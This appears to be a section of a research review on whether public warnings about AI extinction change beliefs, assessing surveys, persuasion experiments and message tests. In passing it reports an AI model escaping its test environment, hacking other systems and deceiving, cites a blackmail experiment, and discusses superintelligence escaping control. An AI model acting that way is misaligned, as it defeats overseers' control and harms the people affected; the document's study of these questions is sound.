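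- The film implies that most experts accept its main assumptions. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median dates for AGI were 20 to 90 years later than in the scenario.

Progress since then has weakened the argument that the forecast is too fast. According to figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone has kept doubling about every seven months. People who took METR's trend seriously in 2025 have so far predicted progress better than those who expected it to break down. Both surveys are also more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

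The first two caveats still hold, because the film presented a guess, even if that guess turns out well, and viewers in 2025 deserved to know that. Marcus, Davis and Witkin's point also holds despite the new evidence, since fast improvement on test tasks may not carry over to messier work. Fast progress is also little evidence for the film's darkest ending, in which superintelligence develops goals that conflict with people's and then escapes their control, because it could arrive early without doing either.

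### What systematic studies have found

Individual videos show what some creators say about AGI. To measure how often creators say it, researchers have to define a set of videos or posts in advance and review every one.

In *YouTube Content Creators and AI Imaginaries*, Padilla (2026) collected 60,603 videos about AI from 2023 and 2024, narrowed them to 514 in Spanish with titles asking what AI is, and analysed the captions of the 31 with more than 10,000 views. Six raised the possibility of a machine uprising, including AI taking control of nuclear weapons and deliberately destroying humanity. Padilla calls alarmist stories "particularly prevalent", but the other 25 videos didn't mention an uprising, and their creators were generally optimistic about AI's effect on work and the economy.

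Padilla's more striking finding is that the creators explained little about how AI works. Nearly all compared AI to human intelligence, and only one, on a mathematics channel, defined it as a set of mathematical methods. Several said that AI "suddenly acquires skills that no one taught it", which makes it sound uncontrollable without telling viewers how training works. The sample is small, covers one language, and consists of general introductions to AI rather than videos by safety advocates.

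The sociologist Tina Law at UC Davis is working on a much larger study, building a database of more than 50,000 YouTube videos about AI from 2019 to 2025. It has no results on AGI risk yet. Law's first impression is that the videos vary widely, from explanations of machine learning to advice on starting a business with AI, and that AI companies made some of them. If that holds up, someone who searches YouTube for AI may see few warnings about extinction unless YouTube recommends such videos based on that person's preferences.

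Fabrizio Gilardi and four co-authors proposed four broader narratives about AI in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) summarises the first three as claims that future AI could escape human control, that rapid development will solve global problems at minimal risk, and that society should deal with present harms such as deepfakes. The fourth balances the different risks. The categories are useful for sorting videos, but Gilardi and his co-authors did not count how often each narrative appears. They called for independent research on who promotes each one and what effect it has, according to the Hertie School, a university in Berlin where one of them works.

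In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to find themes in millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts about AI. They also interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three recurring debates: whether people design AI's abilities or those abilities emerge from training on a huge scale, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down AI development. The second debate resembles the split that Field found among experts. A creator who calls AI "a new species" implies that its abilities emerge from training and that it is something like a mind, without arguing for either.

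The most detailed study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast features long conversations with many prominent AI researchers and executives. Two language models independently broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third combined the results. Two people checked 200 of these arguments, found nothing in them that the models had invented, and had no reservations about 196.

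The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Koçak and colleagues paired each pessimistic conclusion with each optimistic one from a different speaker, and found that the two contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. They then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. The last column of the table gives the share to expect if people disagreed about each kind of statement in proportion to how often they made it.

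| What the speakers disagreed about | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. The most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Optimists replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, or that AI will lack the drives that animals evolved.

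These results suggest a weakness in videos that present a laboratory finding as a sign of future danger. Such videos add a fact about current systems, but most of the disagreement is about other questions. LeCun, for example, could accept every number in the blackmail experiment and still expect developers to fix the problem as they go. To change an optimist's mind, a creator would need to explain why those fixes might fail.

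Across all the AI topics discussed on Fridman's podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. Speakers left at least one premise unstated for 76% of all conclusions. Fridman's guests often have hours to talk, so a creator with ten minutes will probably leave out more. However, the study covers one podcast with mostly expert guests, and it does not show what listeners took from the arguments.

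Prominent people in AI may also talk about different dangers from the ones that worry the public. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of people on *TIME* magazine's 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI with those of 330 American adults, chosen to match the population on age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The influential people's views came from interviews in the magazine, while the adults in the sample were asked to write down their hopes and fears.

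Moreira and colleagues conclude that the public fears AI getting out of control, while influential people emphasise regulation. Their data support this less clearly than they suggest in their summary. Job loss was the most common theme in both groups, with 144 mentions by the public, and loss of control was not among the five main themes in what the public wrote. Moreira and colleagues also suggest that influential people talk about regulation to distract from their interest in making money, but interviews cannot establish a motive. The list of influential people includes 43 chief executives and founders, so we can learn little about YouTubers from the comparison.

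### The charge that warnings are advertising

A warning that AI could kill everyone implies that AI is extraordinarily powerful, and AI companies sell that power. Coxon insisted in his resignation post that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), a communication scholar at Boston College, replies in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a sincere warning can still work as advertising. "If AI can wipe out civilization," he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations.

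Tenbarge goes further, calling apocalyptic claims a "tried-and-true" way to build market hype and influence regulation. She reports that her followers sent her many anxious messages after Coxon's post, and argues that companies benefit from the panic while other people suffer from AI's pollution, fake nude images and disinformation. She also cites a report that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks. That is a fair reason to doubt how much he learned there, but it also makes him unlikely to have gained much of a stake in the company's share price.

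Serazio's own research fits poorly with his argument that extinction is a good sales pitch. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he found included empowerment and efficiency. If talk of extinction sold AI so well, companies would presumably pay to broadcast it. Anthropic has come close with a commercial about asking the "hard questions" of AI, which Landymore (2026) describes in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. But the company may be selling its own caution more than the power of its product.

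*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest reply to the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment and thereby distracts from present harms. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which funds warnings of this kind, so the paper is not a neutral source. It divides the claim into three questions.

They first ask whether investment rose while people were talking about extinction, and it did. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. They find no evidence that the talk caused the increase, and think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Finally, they ask whether more investment would draw attention away from present harms, and answer that some of the money could go towards reducing those harms.

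Their second answer is reasonable but incomplete. ChatGPT could have caused most of the investment while warnings added to it, and nobody has measured how much the warnings added. Swoboda and colleagues also observe that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. This comparison misses Serazio's point, because the abilities that would make AI dangerous would also make it valuable, whereas being deadly doesn't make a cigarette better. They are more convincing when they argue that frightening the public is risky for a company because it invites regulation.

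The evidence suggests that warnings about extinction do not distract people from AI's immediate harms. Swoboda and colleagues point to laws on deepfakes and to steady or growing interest in AI ethics while talk of extinction increased. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of AI doomsday, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk.

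The charge that extinction warnings are advertising is strongest against executives who own shares in AI companies and weakest against groups like ControlAI, which want to ban the product. Researchers could test whether the warnings help sell AI products or shares by showing some potential customers or investors a warning and others an ordinary advertisement, then asking both groups how much they would pay for them.

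## Experiments on whether warnings change beliefs

Researchers usually test whether a warning changes people's minds by asking them about AI, showing them an article or a video, and asking again. In these studies, the average estimate of the risk has risen by between one and eleven percentage points. The warnings differed across studies, but differences in the participants and questions probably explain much of the variation.

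### Asking the same people twice

In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce threats to human survival, began testing real news items on the public. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes ten surveys of 50 people each, all American or Dutch. Each group read one article or watched one video about the dangers of AI, and estimated before and after how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next century. The average estimate across all 500 participants rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

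The Observatory had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of this 6.8-point rise came from the warnings. Few people already have an estimate of the chance of extinction in mind, so the first question may start them thinking, and their second answer may differ even if they read nothing in between. The Observatory could have measured this effect by giving another 50 people an article about something else.

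Participants also listed, twice, events that could wipe out humanity. On average, 40% of them added AI or moved it up the list the second time, ranging from 26% for the least effective item to 64% for the most effective. This count leaves out anyone who moved AI down, so people who were only wavering can appear to have learned something. When a reader raised a similar objection, Otto replied that the full paper also compares average changes.

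The videos raised estimates 4.8 points more than the articles did. If that is a simple difference between averages, the videos added about ten points and the articles about five. But there were only three videos: one of Elon Musk, one by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fears. The CNN clip had an especially large effect. One reader of Otto's post credited Hawking's reputation, but another pointed out that most of the clip was an interview with a documentary maker, James Barrat, and that an article about Hawking had an unremarkable effect. Three videos are too few to separate the effect of the medium from that of a good speaker.

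The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* reports a second round in April 2023, with 350 Americans and seven items. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* raised the average estimate most, by 11 points. This counts against the theory that blunt warnings make people stop listening, at least among people paid to read to the end. Partly because the two Fox News items raised concern least, the Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade better. But another article in *TIME*, by Barten and Yampolskiy, added only about four points, so the outlet can't be the whole explanation.

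### Guessing what the researcher wants

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot study in which 100 Americans, 20 of them Wilson's friends and family, read one of four short texts and then said whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks. They spent about three minutes on the whole survey, and 79% said they were more concerned. The study was highly vulnerable to demand effects, because people who read an article about AI catastrophe and are then asked about the topic can usually guess which answer would please the researcher.

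Wilson did not ask respondents how concerned they had been beforehand. Three of the five answer options were degrees of "more concerned", one meant no change and one meant less concern. Someone who picked answers at random would have reported more concern 60% of the time. Wilson calls public concern "highly tractable" on this evidence, but the survey mainly shows that people will say a text affected them if asked directly.

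AI Impacts, a research group that surveys experts about AI, got a much weaker result when it asked people for estimates both before and after they read an argument. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by Katja Grace and Nathan Young, which the group published on 4 September 2024, describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. If people had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

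Grace and Young write that the average estimate rose by "about 1.3%". They probably mean percentage points, since they were averaging changes in answers given as percentages, but they do not say so. That would have raised the overall average from 24% to roughly 25%. If they meant a proportional increase, the rise was only 0.3 points. Either way, it was much smaller than the Observatory's 6.8 points.

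One of the eleven texts was a decoy. Grace and Young introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, said it was a pretty good argument about music, so the high rating is not absurd. But the rating does mean that asking "how compelling was this?" is a poor way to measure persuasion. One participant gave an argument four out of five but cut their own estimate from 26% to 0%.

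The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates of extinction risk. Participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction, but the median participant had started at 11%. Several readers noted that a figure of 5% would lower such people's estimates. Creators who quote expert surveys face the same problem, because the number may alarm someone who had never considered extinction but reassure someone who had guessed 20%.

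In the first of the four polls, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who took it, 21 lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall. The size of the reversal is uncertain because they compared separate small polls and did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, but the three-to-one majority in the first poll is unlikely to be due to chance. The result also raises doubts about how well the other studies apply to real life, because most of them used one-sided material, while someone who watches a warning on YouTube may find a rebuttal in the comments or in the next recommended video.

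The answer format also affected the results. Participants who moved a slider changed their answers more often, in both directions, than those who typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Those who chose from buttons gave lower initial estimates. Young thinks this is because the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem acceptable. If the choice of buttons can lower estimates, a change of a point or two after reading an argument is weak evidence of what anyone believes.

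### An audience that chose to come

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for 35 minutes, and then took audience questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 answered an anonymous survey both before and after the event. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

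The median makes the change look larger than it was. Attendees chose from seven ranges, including 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median could only stay the same or jump. It rose 20 points even though 61% of attendees gave the same answer both times. The mean, which takes every answer into account, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, about as much as in the Observatory's first study.

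Most of the movement came from people who had heard little about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | Attendees | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts had about as much room to rise as the newcomers. The simplest explanation for why they didn't is that they already knew the argument. The difference between the groups is some evidence that newcomers were responding to what Soares told them, since experts could guess the desired answer just as easily. It isn't conclusive, because people with no settled view may also be more willing to please. The fall among experts means little, because only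 two people changed their estimates. Field also asked surveyed experts to read excerpts from AI safety writing and found only a slight, inconclusive shift towards concern. A channel whose videos keep reaching the same enthusiasts will probably change few of their estimates.

People who choose to attend a talk about human extinction are unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% of attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. This self-selection can bias the result in either direction. Attendees who came with an open mind may have been easier to persuade than the public, while those who already agreed strongly had less room to move on the priority question. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed.

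Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so another researcher would have been a better judge of whether the talk worked. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses, including social pressure on the audience. Another weakness is that they asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when a good talk may have changed people's sense of how much they had known.

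Kestin raised objections during the event, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Estimates still rose, unlike in the first AI Impacts poll. Soares could reply to each objection, whereas AI Impacts had left the counterarguments unanswered. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested following each counterargument with a response, to test whether people react to the arguments or merely to the fact that someone disagrees. Until someone tries this, neither result predicts how a warning would fare in an ordinary online argument, where both sides keep replying.

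### Experiments with a comparison group

Researchers can avoid the problem of asking people twice by randomly assigning them to see a warning or not, then comparing the two groups. Hoes and Gilardi did this on the largest scale, in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI threatening humanity. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real ones in the style of The New York Times. A control group read none. The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

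That is good evidence of a small effect, but the result depends on the answer format. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The question was also muddled because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, and someone can think AI is capable of killing everyone but very unlikely to do so.

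*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment that Johanna ran for an Oxford master's dissertation, with 1,200 Americans randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups read an article on AI risk with a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone, and the fourth, the control group, read none. The fearful article had the largest effect on perceived risk. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. The share giving the lowest rating was a third of the control group's.

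All three articles increased support for regulating AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more, but the differences were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that hope wins more support for regulation than fear, contrary to an automated summary on the EA Forum. Johanna concludes that fearful emotions were the main cause of the higher risk ratings. But the articles also differed in content, since the hopeful one, unlike the fearful one, described promising safety efforts. Otto pointed out in a comment that with only one article for each tone, some other property of the text could be responsible. Johanna also advises caution, having "tested too many things without robust hypotheses".

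An experiment published in 2025 tested praise for AI as well as warnings. In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI. One group read nothing else, another also read a mock news article on AI's benefits, and a third also read one on its risks. Both articles were just over 400 words long and covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care and education. The risk article lowered people's ratings of AI's future effects in these areas by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the benefits article raised them by 0.40 points. The risk article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the benefits article did not reduce it.

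If this held more widely, the industry's campaigners would have to work harder than its critics to move opinion by the same amount. But the comparison depends on one pair of articles, and no participant read both. The risk article also covered harms such as surveillance and poor writing skills, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about AGI. In an earlier experiment, 55% of people who read a single sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity" supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who saw no message.

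The 2025 experiment may also exaggerate the effect of the articles. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on their article, but they applied no such test to the control group. This left 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read the benefits article and 877 who read the risk article. If the groups started out equal in size, the researchers removed more than a third of the people given an article, and those who remained were the ones willing to read it.

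Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. They randomly assigned 815 Americans to one of five sets of readings. Four sets were neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, with or without phrases such as "how they think". The fifth, which they called "Doomsday", contained excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms. One excerpt compared AI's possible future power to that of nuclear weapons. They included this set to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views at all.

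The 97 people who read the Doomsday set had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society afterward and less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which give how many times more likely the results are if opinions changed than if they didn't. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing, though these figures don't measure how much opinions changed. The result was inconclusive for loss of human control, the outcome closest to AGI risk. Participants had answered different questions about it before and after reading, which makes a real change harder to detect.

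For the Doomsday result, Hou and colleagues compared readers' answers only with their own earlier answers, not with those of the four other randomly assigned groups. Their data are public, so someone could check whether readers of the neutral texts changed as much. The participants were also more attentive than a typical audience. They received $16.50 each, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below seven out of nine on a reading test.

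Language that made AI sound like a person had little or no effect, which suggests creators lose little by avoiding it. But the changes in wording were subtle, and a reader might react more strongly to a creator who calls AI "a new species".

A comparison group does not remove demand effects, because people who have just read an alarming article still know what it was meant to do, while the control group has no such hint. The same applies to experiments that compare extinction with other harms, such as the one by Trippenbach and colleagues.

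### Whether the effect lasts

Nearly all of these researchers questioned people immediately after the reading, video or talk. Any worry about extinction they recorded may have faded within days. The Observatory's first study did not measure how long the change lasted, but Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

*AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, compares several essays on AI risk, including one from Wait But Why. The blogger followed up with participants after a month and reported that another essay was "anomalously bad at maintaining its gains over the month", which implies that the rest held up better. The blogger warned that such differences might be noise. Still, an essay that persuades readers on the day may not be the best choice for creating lasting concern.

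*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gives a more precise figure, though for a different kind of message. British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot, and a month later 36% to 42% of the immediate effect on their opinions remained. If the Observatory's 6.8-point rise had faded at the same rate, 2.4 to 2.9 points would have been left. A video's effect might fade more, because watching is less active than taking part in a conversation.

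People surveyed about AI a month later, ideally among questions on other subjects, are also less likely to remember what the researcher wanted to hear. An effect that lasted that long would more likely reflect a real change of mind.

The Observatory tested at least one real creator's video, PewDiePie's "WE ARE ALL GOING TO D1E. (AI)", but participants signed up through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and reached the video through an online survey form. On YouTube, they would have had to click on it and could have stopped watching at any point, as most viewers of the AI 2027 film evidently did well before the end. None of these studies measured the beliefs of people who came across a creator's warning in their normal feed.

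Multiplying a video's views by the effect measured in a survey would therefore be a mistake. People who choose to watch may already agree, as many of the Harvard audience did, and so change their views less than paid participants, or they may trust the creator and change their views more. An experiment like the one Chmel and colleagues ran with political creators could show which happens, provided the researchers also questioned people who didn't watch.

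## Tests comparing extinction with other AI harms as messages

A poster or short video has room for only one main point, so campaigners need to know whether a warning about extinction works better than one about jobs or children. Experiments that test an extinction warning alone cannot show this. Since late 2025 researchers have compared the harms directly, and extinction has usually done badly. But they have mostly measured which messages people prefer or what people say they would do, so it is unclear how much support a campaign loses by talking about extinction.

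### Choosing the best and worst of four messages

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling.

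Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Respondents have to choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them give every message the highest score. The message about jobs came first and the one about children second, while the one about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents tended to reject the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk scoring lowest. In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues place it last "across all demographics", which slightly overstates the result, because it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

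The scores do not show how many more people would act after reading the jobs message than after reading the extinction message. Suppose 60% of people would sign a petition after the jobs message and 58% after the extinction message. If most readers notice that the jobs message is slightly better, they will pick it nearly every time, and the extinction message will seem ineffective. The scores could be the same if the true figures were 6% and 1%. Trippenbach and colleagues did not ask anyone to sign anything, so they cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

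Their focus groups give reason to doubt that the winning theme would lead to political action. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely thought of their own job as a political matter, and often believed it was up to them to retrain. Other research also suggests that opinions do not reliably predict action. In experiments with persuasive chatbots, conversations raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the effects on attitudes did not predict the effects on behaviour.

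An average score can also hide a committed minority. If 3% of respondents found the extinction messages the most compelling and everyone else disliked them, the theme would finish last, yet 3% of American adults is several million people. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. Mental health scored badly largely because of one line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning respondents picked its messages as best and worst about equally often.

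The test does support choosing jobs or children over extinction if a group wants one line with the widest appeal to Americans. Trippenbach and colleagues go further and conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". Showing that would require a comparison group that read no message, because a message can do worse than five others and still be much better than none. In earlier experiments, articles about extinction did increase concern and support for regulation. The respectable score for weapons of mass destruction also fits poorly with their theory that people shut out reminders of death.

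### Randomised tests with other outcomes

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it planned to give separate groups texts about different AI harms and see whether they would sign a petition or join a campaign. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, describes the resulting March 2026 trial of 3,467 British participants. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

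The top harm scored exactly 100, so the index probably rates each harm relative to the top one. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers all the harms, so it does not show how many signed after reading about extinction.

Jobs ranked first in the American test, but Seismic's six themes did not include the environment, which was the strongest message in Britain. The same jobs message could rank first or a distant second depending on which other messages are tested.

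Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. A lack of anger might explain the extinction message's low score better than its subject does, because a text about the end of humanity can leave readers sad or helpless without giving them anyone to blame. *UK Compass*, a British polling report, compared five policy messages and found that the strongest named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done. A warning about extinction can include all four, and many creators already blame the companies racing to build AGI.

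A survey of almost 6,200 Americans suggests that concrete details also matter. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked when AI companies should face major penalties. About 70% supported them if a chatbot convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. A story about loss of control therefore drew about as much support for penalties as one about a teenager's death when both described a specific event. This does not mean that people find the two equally worrying, since they can want a company punished for something they think will never happen.

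The largest set of experiments, and the closest in format to creators' own work, is in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), which combines tests of more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style videos. Videos that attacked AI in populist terms increased support for the Democratic Party more than videos on other topics did. One example says that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, accuses corporations of planning to keep the profits, and promises everyone a new job, health care and housing. Viewers could like those promises without changing their minds about AI. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls the report "a Democratic Party messaging document". That is a fair description of its purpose, so AI safety groups can learn little about their own cause from the experiments.

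### Putting the harms in order

A speaker with several minutes can discuss more than one harm. The research firm Engagious tested a longer script using a dial test, in which participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message from moment to moment. Researchers can then see which sentences raised or lowered participants' ratings and ask them why.

Engagious held two rounds, in late July and mid-August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends this order:

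1. **Present problems:** jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. **Emerging problems:** an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception.
3. **Future problems:** people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI threatening humanity by itself.
4. **Remedies:** government testing, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch", tighter controls on chip exports, state safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centres.

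The second step was new in August. In July, the script had cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to make catastrophe seem plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, more became known about the reported escape of two OpenAI models from a test environment, which Engagious calls the Hugging Face incident after a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, after the escape, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development.

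Most of the August participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious concludes that learning about it made future dangers seem plausible to people who would otherwise have dismissed them as fearmongering. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the August script also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising. Since Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, it cannot tell how much each change contributed.

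Groups this small also cannot show what share of the public would agree. If a firm picked ten conservative men at random and seven liked the script, the true share among all conservative men could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. In practice, focus group recruiters find people who are available and willing to talk, and participants can influence one another during the discussion. Dial tests are better for finding sentences that confuse or annoy people, because a writer can fix those without knowing exactly how many people react that way.

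The recommended order would cause another problem for creators. Researchers pay focus group participants to stay to the end, but many people leave a video early. If a YouTube script saves extinction for its third part, many viewers might hear only its complaints about jobs and data centres.

### Who delivers the warning

The July result suggests that AI executives are poor messengers to conservatives, who may suspect them of advertising or dislike them. But Engagious replaced the executives with an event rather than with other speakers, so conservatives might still have believed the same warning from a general or a pastor.

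Toscano and Stone compared quotations from well-known people, removing the names so that respondents would judge only the words. About 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI should "cultivate moral discernment", 44% with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man, and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI is quite possibly the best thing civilisation has created. The pope's statement may have drawn the most agreement because it is hard to object to moral discernment. Testing whether the pope himself is persuasive would require attributing the same sentence to him for some readers and to someone else for others.

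*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which readers saw messages about four policies, including geoengineering and drug imports, with different labels saying who or what had written them. Messages labelled as AI-generated were no less persuasive. This is weak evidence about creators because readers had no prior attachment to the supposed writers. If creators persuade mainly because viewers feel they know them, an experiment with unfamiliar authors will miss most of the effect.

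### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Some critics think that warnings about extinction do damage even when they succeed, because attention is limited and people who worry about a future superintelligence will pay less attention to biased algorithms, deepfakes and job losses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes the 2023 *Nature* editorial as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* accuses executives of deliberately using these warnings to draw attention away from the harm their products already do.

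*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee took a milder position. The committee accepted that catastrophe was possible, but thought fears for humanity's survival were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

Hoes and Gilardi designed their three experiments to test this claim. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Besides the group that read headlines about extinction and the control group that read none, one group read about present harms and another about AI's benefits. If extinction talk distracts people, those who read about extinction should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. These are the differences:

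| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Difference from control group | Significant after correction for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
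| Impact if they happened (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction from what the distraction claim predicts. The exception, in the second experiment, did not reappear in the third and larger one. A non-significant result can still hide a real effect, but by the usual 95% standard, the third experiment's figures rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point scales. Reading five headlines about extinction therefore reduced people's worry about present harms little, if at all.

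The participants also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Yet they rated the two about equal in impact, which is strange, because someone who took the end of humanity literally would surely have rated it worse than misinformation or biased software. Perhaps the participants were rating how real each danger felt, which would fit Seismic's view that extinction is too abstract for most people.

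However, individual worry differs from public attention. A participant could give every harm the highest rating, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time for debate. An hour of hearings on superintelligence might replace an hour on deepfakes even if every voter still worried about both. Hoes and Gilardi did not study editors or lawmakers, and their participants read the headlines once, not every day for months.

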